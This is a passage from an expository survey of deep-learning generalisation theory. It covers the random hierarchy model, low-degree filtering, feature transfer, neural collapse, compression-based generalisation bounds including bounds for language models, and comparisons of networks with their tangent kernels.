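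*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the images in ImageNet vary along about 50 effective dimensions. Learning a task with that many dimensions and no special structure would require more than 10^20 examples, but the full ImageNet collection has about 10^7. Networks can still learn from it, so the task must have structure that they exploit.

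Some kinds of structure make a target easier to learn without explaining why depth is needed. If the output varies smoothly, or the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface, kernel methods benefit too. If the target depends on only a few directions in the input space, one hidden layer is enough. If the target is a sum of terms that each depend on one small patch of an image, even a lazily trained convolutional network can learn it, but such a target includes no interactions between distant patches.

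Cagnetta and colleagues therefore turn to hierarchy. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, gives the example of a dog, which consists of a head and limbs. The head consists of eyes, nose and mouth, which consist of textures and edges. Each part can also take several forms without changing the label. For example, the dog's eyes can be open or closed.

### The random hierarchy model

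Cagnetta and colleagues built an artificial classification task with exactly this structure and called it the random hierarchy model. It generates each example from the label downwards:

1. Pick one of n_c classes. Each class has m alternative expansions, and each expansion is a string of s symbols from a vocabulary of v symbols. Pick one expansion at random.
2. Replace every symbol in the string with one of its own m expansions, again a string of s symbols, from the vocabulary of the next level down.
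3. Stop after L rounds of expansion. The input is the resulting string of d = s^L symbols, and the network receives only this string and the class label.

The expansion rules are random but stay fixed for the whole task. No string can come from two different symbols, so the label is never ambiguous. Strings that come from the same symbol are synonyms, and swapping one for another never changes the class. A learner that knew the lowest-level synonyms could replace each string of s symbols with the symbol above it, making the input s times shorter. Repeating this L times would leave only the class.

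Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of various depths in the rich regime and recorded how many examples each needed to bring its test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. For convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, the number was close to

P* = n_c · m^L

Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. The table applies the formula to a task with two-symbol strings (s = 2), eight classes, eight expansions and eight vocabulary symbols (n_c = m = v = 8). Every possible string occurs here.

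| Levels L | Input length d | Possible inputs | Examples needed by a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | about 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 |

Each extra level doubles the input length, d, and squares the number of possible inputs, but multiplies the examples needed by only eight. The number of examples here therefore grows as d³ rather than exponentially with d.

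Networks with one hidden layer did far worse. In experiments with two levels, they needed a fixed share of all possible inputs to reduce the error to 70% of the guessing error, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with d. Deep networks that trained lazily also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the tree. Depth is therefore not enough unless the layers also change what they represent during training.

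### How a network finds the synonyms

The formula for P* follows from a counting argument. At any one position in the input, one can count how often each lowest-level pair of symbols appears in each class. Synonymous pairs come from the same higher-level symbol, so they have the same class frequencies, while other pairs almost always have different ones. One can therefore identify synonyms by comparing these frequencies, provided the training set is large enough to measure them.

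With the numbers in the table and three levels, each class offers 8³ = 512 sequences of choices that lead to the pair at a given position. They end in 64 different pairs, so about 8 sequences lead to each pair. Because the rules are random, this number typically varies by √8, or 35% of its mean, and this variation is the signal. In a training set of P examples, a particular pair and class occur together at that position about P/512 times. At P = 4,096 this is 8 times, with a sampling error of √8, again 35%. In general, the signal and the sampling error are equal when P = n_c · m^L. (The argument treats the choices as independent and m as large.)

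Gradient descent can use these counts. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that, in a small network that receives only one patch of the input, the first gradient step changes each hidden activation by an amount that depends only on how often the patch occurs with each class. As the training set grows, synonyms therefore produce the same activations.

To look for the same effect in full networks, they swapped synonyms in the input and measured the squared change in each layer's activations, divided by the squared difference between the activations for two unrelated inputs. This ratio fell from near 1 to near 0 when the training set reached about P* examples. Layers from the second onwards became invariant to the lowest-level synonyms, layers from the third onwards to synonyms one level up, and so on, all at about the same training-set size.

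They also built a version of the task that keeps the hierarchy but makes every pair of symbols equally common in every class, at every level, so the pair counts carry no information about the class. Deep networks with a matching architecture then did little better than guessing, in most cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. As with staircase functions, the network can learn the hierarchy only if the labels correlate with the lower-level features before it has learned the higher-level ones.

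In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network that learns one layer at a time needs only slightly more than m^L examples, for a fixed number of classes. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially many. The proof assumes that the designer knows s and has matched the network's patches to the tree. The network needs to learn only substitutes that the next layer can use, not the actual rules, which generally cannot be recovered from inputs and labels alone. Someone who inspects such a network may therefore not find the task's own symbols in it.

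Backpropagation isn't essential either. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) reports that CLAPP, a model trained without it, learns the same hierarchy from a comparable number of examples.

### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

The random hierarchy model is a single family of tasks. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a procedure for predicting what each layer will learn from any dataset, given the layer below. Let z(x) be the current representation of the input x, and y the label, shifted so that its average is zero. The procedure computes two averages over the training set:

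u = average of y · z(x)

C = average of y · z(x) z(x)ᵀ

The vector u is the direction in the representation that has the strongest linear correlation with the label. The eigenvectors of the matrix C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the directions v for which (v·z)² correlates most strongly with the label. A filter step keeps only the representation's components along u and these eigenvectors. A lift step then passes these few values through random weights and a nonlinearity to produce a longer list of numbers, which is the next representation. After the last layer, a linear readout gives the answer.

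For example, in an XOR task, let the input have 100 coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and let y = x1x2. Then u is zero, and every entry of C is zero except the two for the pair (x1, x2), which equal 1. The only eigenvectors of C with nonzero eigenvalues point along x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The filter reduces the 100 coordinates to these two, and after the lift a linear readout can compute the product.

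Gradient descent approximates this procedure under special conditions: the starting weights must be very small, and smaller still in later layers, and the layers must train one after another. Early in training, each step changes a neuron's weights w by approximately c0·u + c1·C·w, where c0 and c1 are constants that depend on the starting weights. Repeated multiplication by C amplifies its leading eigenvectors. Terms of higher degree have little effect at this stage because random starting weights barely overlap with them. Slides on the work, also titled *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, report that on CIFAR-10 the correlation between the labels and these higher-degree terms falls steadily as the degree increases.

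The theory predicts that a layer will pick features whose squares correlate with the label and which are simple, meaning that small weights on the current representation can express them. Simplicity therefore depends on the layer, and a feature that is complicated in terms of pixels may be simple in terms of the second layer's activations. The theory also predicts that a feature will appear only once its true correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise, which is roughly proportional to √(D/n) for n examples and D effective directions still in competition. Features should therefore emerge one by one, and fairly abruptly, as the training set grows.

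In one solvable case, the label depends on a single hidden quantity. That quantity is quadratic in 10 intermediate quantities, and each of those is quadratic in the 100 inputs. A fixed kernel has to fit a function of at least fourth degree in the inputs, so it needs on the order of 100⁴ = 100 million examples to do better than guessing. Filtering finds the 10 intermediate quantities from about 100² × 10 = 100,000 examples. That leaves only a quadratic problem in 10 variables and a one-dimensional fit. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped at about the predicted number of examples. Recursive feature machines probably cannot reduce the number of examples in this way, because their first fit uses a fixed kernel.

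Dandi and colleagues tested their procedure on real images from CIFAR-10, grouped into two classes, animals and vehicles. It had a lower test error than fixed random features. It matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training was short, but gradient descent did better with more data and more steps. They also compared the directions the procedure found from n images with those it found from 60,000. Most of the directions became recognisable near the predicted value of n.

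The closest check on the theory's account of gradient descent used a network with four hidden layers. When the layers trained one at a time, each layer's main directions moved towards the predicted ones during its turn and then stopped changing. These distinct steps disappeared when all the layers trained together, as they do in ordinary practice. The theory describes early learning and leaves out how lower layers later adjust to what higher layers have learned. It does not yet cover attention layers, which language models depend on.

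### Edges, textures, parts and objects

The idea that layers build up parts owes much to the pictures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet. For a given feature map (one filter's activations across the image), they found the nine images that activated it most strongly. To show which part of each image was responsible, they set all the other activations in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, down to the pixels.

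The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth responded to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50 passes. The nine images for one map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

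In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how well such features work for other tasks. They split ImageNet at random into two sets of 500 classes and trained an eight-layer network on one set. They then copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other set. Copying one or two layers barely lowered accuracy, but copying four or more clearly lowered it.

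Part of the loss in accuracy came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other, rather than from specialised features. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones on the same classes as before, accuracy still fell if they cut the network in the middle, because the upper layers couldn't relearn this adaptation alone. This effect explained most of the loss at layers three to five, and specialisation explained most of it at layers six and seven.

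When the copied layers were trained further, the new network beat one trained from scratch by 1.6 percentage points on average. Training longer on the same classes did not produce this gain. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the benefit of copied weights to more stable gradients, so not all of the gain is evidence that the features are general.

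Yosinski and colleagues also found that untrained lower layers with random weights did worse on ImageNet than studies of smaller datasets had suggested. The strong result for random filters on CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for harder tasks.

Networks with very different training objectives develop edge filters in their first layer, so we can learn little about any particular task from these filters. Dandi and colleagues obtained colour and edge filters from CIFAR-10 just by computing the eigenvectors of C for small patches. In deeper layers of their procedure, a feature that began as a general edge detector responded only to more specific patterns. This helps explain the 2013 pictures, at least for the lower layers.

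### Class separation and neural collapse

Representations also lose detail that is irrelevant to the class. Zeiler and Fergus slightly shifted and rescaled photographs and found large changes in the first layer's activations but much smaller ones in the seventh. Later studies cited by Cagnetta and colleagues found that a representation's effective dimension and its sensitivity to smooth distortions of the image eventually fall with depth. As differences within a class shrink relative to those between classes, a linear readout can separate the classes more easily.

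Petrini found that networks less sensitive to such distortions tend to be more accurate. But the architecture has to suit the task. Training a fully connected network on images makes it more sensitive to these distortions, so a kernel method may be the better choice.

The last hidden layer takes this separation to an extreme. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training set. They measured each class's mean activation relative to the average over all classes, and found four changes that they named neural collapse:

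- The activations of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and spread out as far as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which gives 180° for two classes, 120° for three and about 96° for ten.
- The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

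The pattern appeared in three architectures and on seven datasets. For each combination, Papyan and colleagues tried 10 or 25 step sizes and kept the network with the lowest final test error. Test accuracy improved during the same phase of training, and they attributed this to the geometry. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still says the structure can improve generalisation.

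The evidence linking neural collapse to generalisation is weak. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse on the training images need not extend to test images. In several settings, more collapse went with worse performance on test data or new tasks. Networks that memorise random labels can also collapse. Neural collapse reliably describes how the last layer's features end up arranged, but it does not explain why the earlier layers learned features that work on new images.

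### Whether real data are hierarchical

The solvable models are built with the hierarchy that makes depth useful. Results from these models show that networks can exploit this hierarchy and how many examples they need to do so, but not that photographs or sentences have it. Simon and colleagues concede that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

Cagnetta and colleagues roughly check their formula against CIFAR-10. If the dataset had three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per part, the formula would give about 1,000 to 30,000 examples for the 10 classes, which is comparable to the number modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in CIFAR-10, and with four levels the formula gives about 6,000 to 500,000.

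A better test uses diffusion models, which learn to restore data partly destroyed by noise. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, first worked out what should happen in the random hierarchy model. After a little noise, the restored string differs from the original in a few isolated symbols. With more noise, a higher-level symbol may change, and the whole block of symbols below it then changes together. These blocks are largest at the noise level where the original class becomes unrecoverable, and they shrink beyond it. In a comparison dataset with long-range correlations but no hierarchy, the changing regions kept growing with the noise.

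The peak appeared in both text and images. Sclocchi and colleagues masked words in Wikipedia passages and had a language diffusion model fill them in. The correlated changes extended furthest, at seven to eight tokens (words or pieces of words), when about 60% of the text was masked. In ImageNet photographs, the peak came at 60 to 70% of the full noising process, which is also where the class tended to change. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), by three of the same researchers, had found that some low-level features of the original image survive after the class changes. Hierarchically structured data would produce this, since different objects can share the same small parts.

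These results favour hierarchy over one simple alternative, and other kinds of structure might also produce a peak. Some of the apparent hierarchy could also come from the trained networks used in the experiments, since one network restores the text or image and, for photographs, another measures the change. Linguists have long described grammar as approximately hierarchical, which is independent support for hierarchy in language, though it is unclear how much of meaning follows the same pattern. Neither diffusion study gives values of m or L for real data, and without them the formula n_c · m^L cannot predict how many photographs or sentences a network requires.

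## The case that a preference for simple functions explains generalisation

Very many settings of a network's weights fit the training data, and most of them would fail on new data. The main rival explanation of why trained networks generalise is that they tend to learn the simplest function that fits, which works well if the real pattern is also fairly simple. This explanation does not involve layers or features, so it would apply equally to any other flexible model with the same tendency.

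### A polynomial that behaves like a network

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this leaning a soft inductive bias. A hard bias rules functions out, as a convolutional architecture does. A soft bias keeps every function available but makes some of them more expensive. His running example is a polynomial, f(x) = w0 + w1x + … + wJx^J, of much higher degree than the data need. Training minimises

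error on the training data + Σ γ^j wj², with γ > 1

With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and 1,024 if it is on x^10. If the training points lie on a straight line, infinitely many high-degree polynomials pass through all of them, but the line has the smallest penalty. If the points follow a curve, the fit uses higher powers only as much as necessary. If the points are pure noise, a polynomial of degree 150 can still pass through every one, as long as the error term is weighted heavily enough. The polynomial can therefore memorise noise and yet fit structured data sensibly, the same combination that Zhang and colleagues found puzzling in networks.

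Wilson also compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised ones of degrees 2 and 15, on three problems of increasing complexity and with training sets of various sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others every time.

His other example is a Gaussian process, a kernel method that assigns a probability to every function in advance and then updates those probabilities on the data. Its kernel is fixed, so it learns no features. He trained one on CIFAR-10 after altering a growing share of the training labels. It fitted all the labels each time, and its accuracy on test images declined steadily instead of collapsing. The more labels he altered, the lower the probability the model had given to the training labels in advance, so corrupted labels are harder to explain under the model's own assumptions.

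These examples show that a learner can fit noise and still generalise without learning any features, but they don't show that fixed features are good enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels made over three times as many test errors on CIFAR-10 as a small network. Wilson would agree, since he writes that representation learning is "largely what sets neural networks apart from other model classes". His example is predicting the angle at which a face is turned. A fixed kernel can handle 60 degrees if its training data includes many faces at 59 and 61, while a network that has learned to treat faces at similar angles as similar can do it from examples at distant angles. He objects to the idea that fitting noise, or having more weights than examples, calls for a new theory of generalisation.

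### What a small file guarantees

An old theorem makes the appeal to simplicity precise. Suppose that each error lies between 0 and Δ, and that before seeing any data we give every function h the learner might return a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ]

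Here R(h) is the expected error on new data and R̂(h) is the training error. For a single h fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability of R̂(h) being more than ε below R(h) is at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²). To cover every h at once, we allow each one a failure probability of δP(h), so that the probabilities add up to at most δ, and solve for ε. The resulting bound depends on the weight P(h) of the function that training found, but not on how many functions the network could express.

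To favour simple functions, let P(h) = 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h, given the architecture. Nobody can compute K in general, but any compressed file of the network gives an upper limit on it. For a file of C bits, ln 1/P(h) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, up to a constant. The table applies this limit to one million examples, with error measured on a scale from 0 to 1, at 95% confidence.

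| Compressed network | Bits | ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ | Largest gap between test and training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kB | 80,000 | 55,477 | 0.17 |
| 50 kB | 400,000 | 277,288 | 0.37 |
| 1 MB | 8,000,000 | 5,545,212 | 1.67 (no guarantee) |

The bound also distinguishes between the two kinds of training run in the random-label experiment. Anyone who has the images can recover the labels from a network that has memorised them. Random labels in ten classes for 50,000 images take about 166,000 bits to store, so the network's file must be at least about that long. The bound on the gap is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The same architecture trained on true labels may compress much further. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization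 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such guarantees apply to the compressed network and may not hold for the original.

### Bounds for large language models

Language models need a modified theorem, because their loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text depend on each other. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, prove one in which the gap is at most roughly

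C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

C is the code length of the model divided by the number of training tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. They evaluated it on the Pythia family of models, at about 20 training tokens per weight, which makes the best use of a given computing budget. To get a short code, they rounded each weight to 4 bits. In a typical case with 3 bits per weight, the guaranteed gap, including the increase in loss from rounding, is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). This guarantee is loose, since the gap is almost as large as the training loss of about 2 nats, but the two together are still far below the loss of about 11 nats from guessing among 50,000 tokens.

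A code that stores every weight gets longer as the network gets larger, even if the network has learned little. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead. A student model generates candidate batches of text, using reproducible random numbers. A teacher model, trained on real text, determines which candidate the student trains on next, and the code records only that batch's position among the candidates. This takes few bits when the teacher and student already agree. Anyone with the starting weights and the recorded choices can rerun the training and rebuild the student exactly.

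The resulting codes take about 1 bit per weight for models trained at the ratio of 20 tokens per weight. By the formula above, going from 4 bits to 1 shrinks the two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), from about 2.0 nats in total to about 0.6. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer bits to reach a given loss, and that the bound tightens as models grow. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, as expected from gradual overfitting. The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher or a model trained in the ordinary way. It also covers only next-token prediction in contexts like those seen in training, not the quality of a whole generated text.

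### Simple functions before any training

These bounds apply whatever process found the simple solution. One account is that the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture and exists before training starts. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks with seven true-or-false inputs and one true-or-false output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. They drew the weights at random many times, recorded the string that each network computed, and measured its complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten it. Simple strings came up repeatedly, whereas the same string would practically never come up twice if all functions were equally likely. The probability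 of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity.

We can see how this can happen in a single unit that returns true when w1x1 + … + w7x7 is above zero, where each input is 0 or 1. If all seven weights are negative, which happens in one random draw out of 128, the unit returns false for every input. So 1/128 of all weight settings produce just one of the 2^128 possible functions. A function with an intricate pattern requires the weights to meet many conditions at once, so far fewer settings produce it. The theorem also allows P(h) to be the probability of a function h under random weights, because that probability is fixed before any data arrive.

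In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the preference for simple functions on the same kind of Boolean task by changing the spread of the networks' random weights. A wider spread moves a network from an ordered regime, in which similar inputs give similar outputs, to a chaotic one, in which small differences grow from layer to layer. The chaotic networks had a weaker preference for simple functions and generalised worse on simple targets, even though they fitted the training data. Combining each function's probability under random weights with a measure of its fit to the data predicted quite accurately which functions stochastic gradient descent would reach.

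Chizat and colleagues showed that large starting weights can also make training lazy, meaning that the network's features barely change. Mingard and colleagues may therefore have changed the amount of feature learning along with the preference for simple functions. However, their prediction worked without any account of how features change.

Wilson cites a more drastic test from 2022 by Chiang and colleagues. Instead of using gradient descent, they drew whole sets of weights at random until one fitted the training data. That network generalised about as well as one trained by gradient descent, though the method is only practical for small problems. The result suggests that the optimiser isn't essential to generalisation, but it doesn't settle what role features play, because networks found this way may also contain structured features, as Rubin and colleagues argue.

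The same reasoning may explain why adding weights often doesn't hurt generalisation. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. The weights of a flat solution can therefore be rounded coarsely, which gives it a short code. Wilson argues that flat solutions take up a growing share of the space of possible weights as networks get larger. He still regards the reason larger models compress better as an open question.

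### Tasks on which simplicity is the wrong preference

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target function is simple in the same sense. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning the network's nonlinearity from data, because earlier work had traced much of the preference to the ReLU. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed nonlinearity, and an outer loop adjusted the nonlinearity to lower the error on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output goes up and down along straight lines between pairs of training inputs.

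On four standard image datasets, the search hardly improved on the ReLU. When it started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a smoothed ReLU already in wide use. With the same images, the learned nonlinearities gave clearly better results when the network had to output the class number (such as the digit in the picture) as a quantity instead of choosing among ten classes. On this task, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

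Standard networks also tend to do worse than decision trees on tabular data, where a small change in one column can flip the answer. On 16 such datasets, the learned nonlinearities removed the gap. On some arithmetic tasks, networks fit the training set long before they do well on new examples, a delay called grokking that new nonlinearities could eliminate. Teney and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity is good on average and close to ideal for classifying images, but doesn't suit every task. The preference is therefore only part of the explanation for generalisation, which also depends on the task.

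### Simple in terms of what?

Those who think learned features explain generalisation can accept every bound above and still object that none explains how training arrived at a simple solution. Finzi and colleagues concede this about their own argument. They take the shape of the training curve as given, and write that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

Description length can also be a poor guide to how easily a network learns a function. Take again the label y = x1x2x3, with 100 binary inputs. Naming three coordinates out of 100 takes about 17 bits. A learner that knew the label was such a product could try all 161,700 of them. Each new example would eliminate about half of the wrong ones, so 22 examples would nearly always be enough. By the rough count given earlier, a network trained by gradient descent needs between 10,000 and 1,000,000. The staircase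 x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 has a longer description, about 20 bits, because the order of the coordinates now matters. Yet a feature-learning network needs only on the order of 100 examples to learn it, because each feature it finds makes the next easier to find.

A defender of the simplicity view can fairly reply that the network's own preference matters, not the shortest program. But simplicity then depends on the features the learner has. A learner that works with sines needs only one term to represent a regular wave, while Wilson's polynomial needs many. In Dandi and colleagues' theory, too, simplicity is relative to the layer below. If so, a good measure of a network's complexity should account for its learned features.

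### Measuring complexity on the learned features

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) constructs such a measure. It replaces the weight P(h) of a single function with the total weight of all functions within a distance ε of the trained one. The network's pointwise dimension is the logarithm of 1 over this total. A larger ε includes more functions and lowers the dimension, but it also adds an error of about ε to the bound, so the best ε balances these two effects.

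In a fully connected network, this neighbourhood depends on the features. A change to a layer's weights affects the output only through the activations that those weights multiply. If the activations of 4,096 units vary along only 22 directions to any noticeable extent, then changes to the weights that involve only the other directions hardly matter, and nobody needs to specify those weights precisely. For a network whose layer l has d_l units, Li and Xu arrive, up to constants and logarithms, at

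test loss − training loss ≲ √[ (1/n) Σ (d_l + d_(l−1)) · d_eff(l−1) ]

where the sum runs over the layers. The effective dimension d_eff(l−1) counts the directions in which the features of the layer below vary by more than a threshold, each weighted by the logarithm of how far it exceeds the threshold. Every such direction takes d_(l−1) numbers to specify, and d_l weights read from it. They call the sum the Riemannian dimension.

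They computed it for fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the width of most hidden layers rose from 64 to 4,096, the number of weights grew from 6 million to 115 million, but the Riemannian dimension fell from 64 million to 48 million. In one middle layer, the features used 23 directions out of 64 in the narrowest network and 22 out of 4,096 in the widest. On CIFAR-10 they used residual networks, a kind of convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. The dimension fell from 8.8 million with 20 layers to 2.6 million with 110, and the gap between test and training error fell from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points.

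These bounds are too large to guarantee anything. With 60,000 training images and a dimension of 48 million, the square root in the bound is about 28, but an error gap can't exceed 1. The case for the measure therefore rests on its trend, and the evidence for that is mixed. On MNIST, the dimension fell steadily while the actual gap moved between 1.6 and 2.2 points with no clear direction. On CIFAR-10, the effective number of directions in the input layer fell from 384 in the shallowest network to 0 in the deepest, although both received the same kind of images. That part of the fall must come from the size of the weights or the choice of threshold, which also enter the calculation, and not from learned features. The theorem covers only fully connected networks. The version that uses only the training sample also assumes that new inputs vary along nearly the same feature directions as the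 training inputs. Li and Xu leave showing when this holds as an open problem.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts features more directly. Its complexity term is P ln(em/P), which is approximately the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features from a list of m. Further terms account for the accuracy lost by keeping only those features.

### Errors that never reach the test set

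In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) follow the network's outputs during training instead of measuring its complexity at the end. For a network with a single output, a pattern of errors across the training examples is a direction in a space with one coordinate per example. Their central quantity, the cumulative dissipation, is the total training loss that gradient descent removes along each direction over the whole run, calculated using the tangent kernel as it changes. The directions along which training removes some loss make up the signal channel, and those along which it removes none make up the reservoir.

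They prove that errors in the reservoir have no effect on any test prediction. For example, the same photograph might appear twice in the training set, labelled +1 once and −1 by mistake the other time. Both copies have the same gradient, so the part of the error that differs between them cancels out of every weight update and can't affect the output for a new photograph. The proof holds for both lazy networks and networks that change their features, and learned features help determine which directions end up in the reservoir.

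For a squared loss, they also prove that the change in the test outputs over a run is a fixed linear function of the change in the training outputs. In their experiment, the tangent kernel moved by up to 4.8 times its original size, far outside the lazy regime, and the outputs predicted by this function had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual ones. But the function depends on the whole path of training, so it can describe a run only after the run has finished.

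The reservoir theorem also leaves out the case that started the debate, a network that fits every noisy label exactly. Such a network has no error left in the reservoir, so under a squared loss all the noise it fitted has gone through the signal channel. Longer training makes this more likely. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026), which extends the theorem, finds that the signal channel, counted from a fixed starting time, can only grow. Litman and Guo have a different argument for noise inside the channel. Real patterns push the weights the same way in batch after batch, so their effect grows in proportion to training time, while random differences between batches partly cancel and grow only with the square root of training time. The argument assumes that swapping a couple of training examples would hardly change the relevant gradients.

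The argument suggests updating a weight only when the examples in a batch agree enough on the direction. Litman and Guo added this rule to a standard optimiser and trained a two-layer network on division modulo 97, a task known for grokking. The network reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 without the rule. The rule also helped when they fine-tuned a language model with half a billion weights on preference data in which 30% of the labels were swapped. They have not tested it on larger models.

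## Testing whether better features cause better generalisation

Supporters of the feature account and of the simplicity account agree that trained networks contain features, but disagree about whether those features are why the networks do well on new data. If they are, freezing a network's features should hurt its performance, and giving a learner good features should help. If networks generalise because they are biased towards simple functions, fixed features can be enough, as long as the learner is biased towards the right kind of function.

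### Networks against their own kernels on images

The obvious test is to compare a network with its own neural tangent kernel on real images. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) ran this comparison on CIFAR-10 in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, after finding the first efficient way to compute the kernel exactly for convolutional networks. They left out data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) and other common aids so that the network and the kernel were trained on the same images. Some of the architectures used global average pooling, which averages each filter's activations over the whole image before the readout.

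| Layers | Plain network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

With pooling and at least four layers, the network was 5 to 7 points more accurate than its kernel. Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate at three, four and six layers, but the network was 11 points more accurate at 21. As depth increased, the kernels without pooling stayed between 64% and 66%, while the networks without pooling rose from 60% to 76%. That pattern fits the random hierarchy model, where depth helps only if the layers can change what they represent.

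Pooling alone added 6 to 13 points to the kernels' accuracy, and later designs raised accuracy further. In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) built small shifts of the image into a kernel, added mirrored copies of the training images, and reached 89%, matching AlexNet, the trained network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) reached 91.2% with a pure kernel method and a training set expanded twentyfold by augmentation. In *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021), the kernel for one convolutional design scored 87.9%, while the trained network of the same design scored about 83% at best.

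None of these kernels learned features, but they had good features for photographs because people had built their knowledge of photographs into the design. The kernel results therefore count against the claim that a network must learn good features during training to generalise well, but not against the broader claim that generalising well requires good features.

A difference in accuracy can also have causes unrelated to features. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that kernels beat fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. The difference disappeared when they averaged the predictions of several networks trained from different starting weights, so they attributed it mainly to random variation between training runs. Convolutional networks with pooling, however, beat the corresponding kernels. Removing some of the correlations between pixels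 beforehand brought the kernel to within 1 or 2 percentage points of the network, but averaging several networks put them clearly ahead of the best kernel.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that such comparisons can favour either method at a single dataset size, and that the rate of improvement with more data is a better measure. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. Test error fell roughly as n^(−β) for n training images, with β = 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel of the actual network at its starting weights. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as many images for the network, 26 times as many for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times as many for the kernel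 at the starting weights.

They also varied the width, since very wide networks in their set-up behave like their kernels. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered the error and then raised it towards the kernel's level. The number of weights doesn't easily explain this, since the networks that did worse had more of them.

In their most informative experiment, they trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, froze each network's tangent kernel at the end of training, and used the frozen kernel to fit just 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images performed better. The improvement must have come from the features the networks had learned.

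### Where fixed features do as well or better

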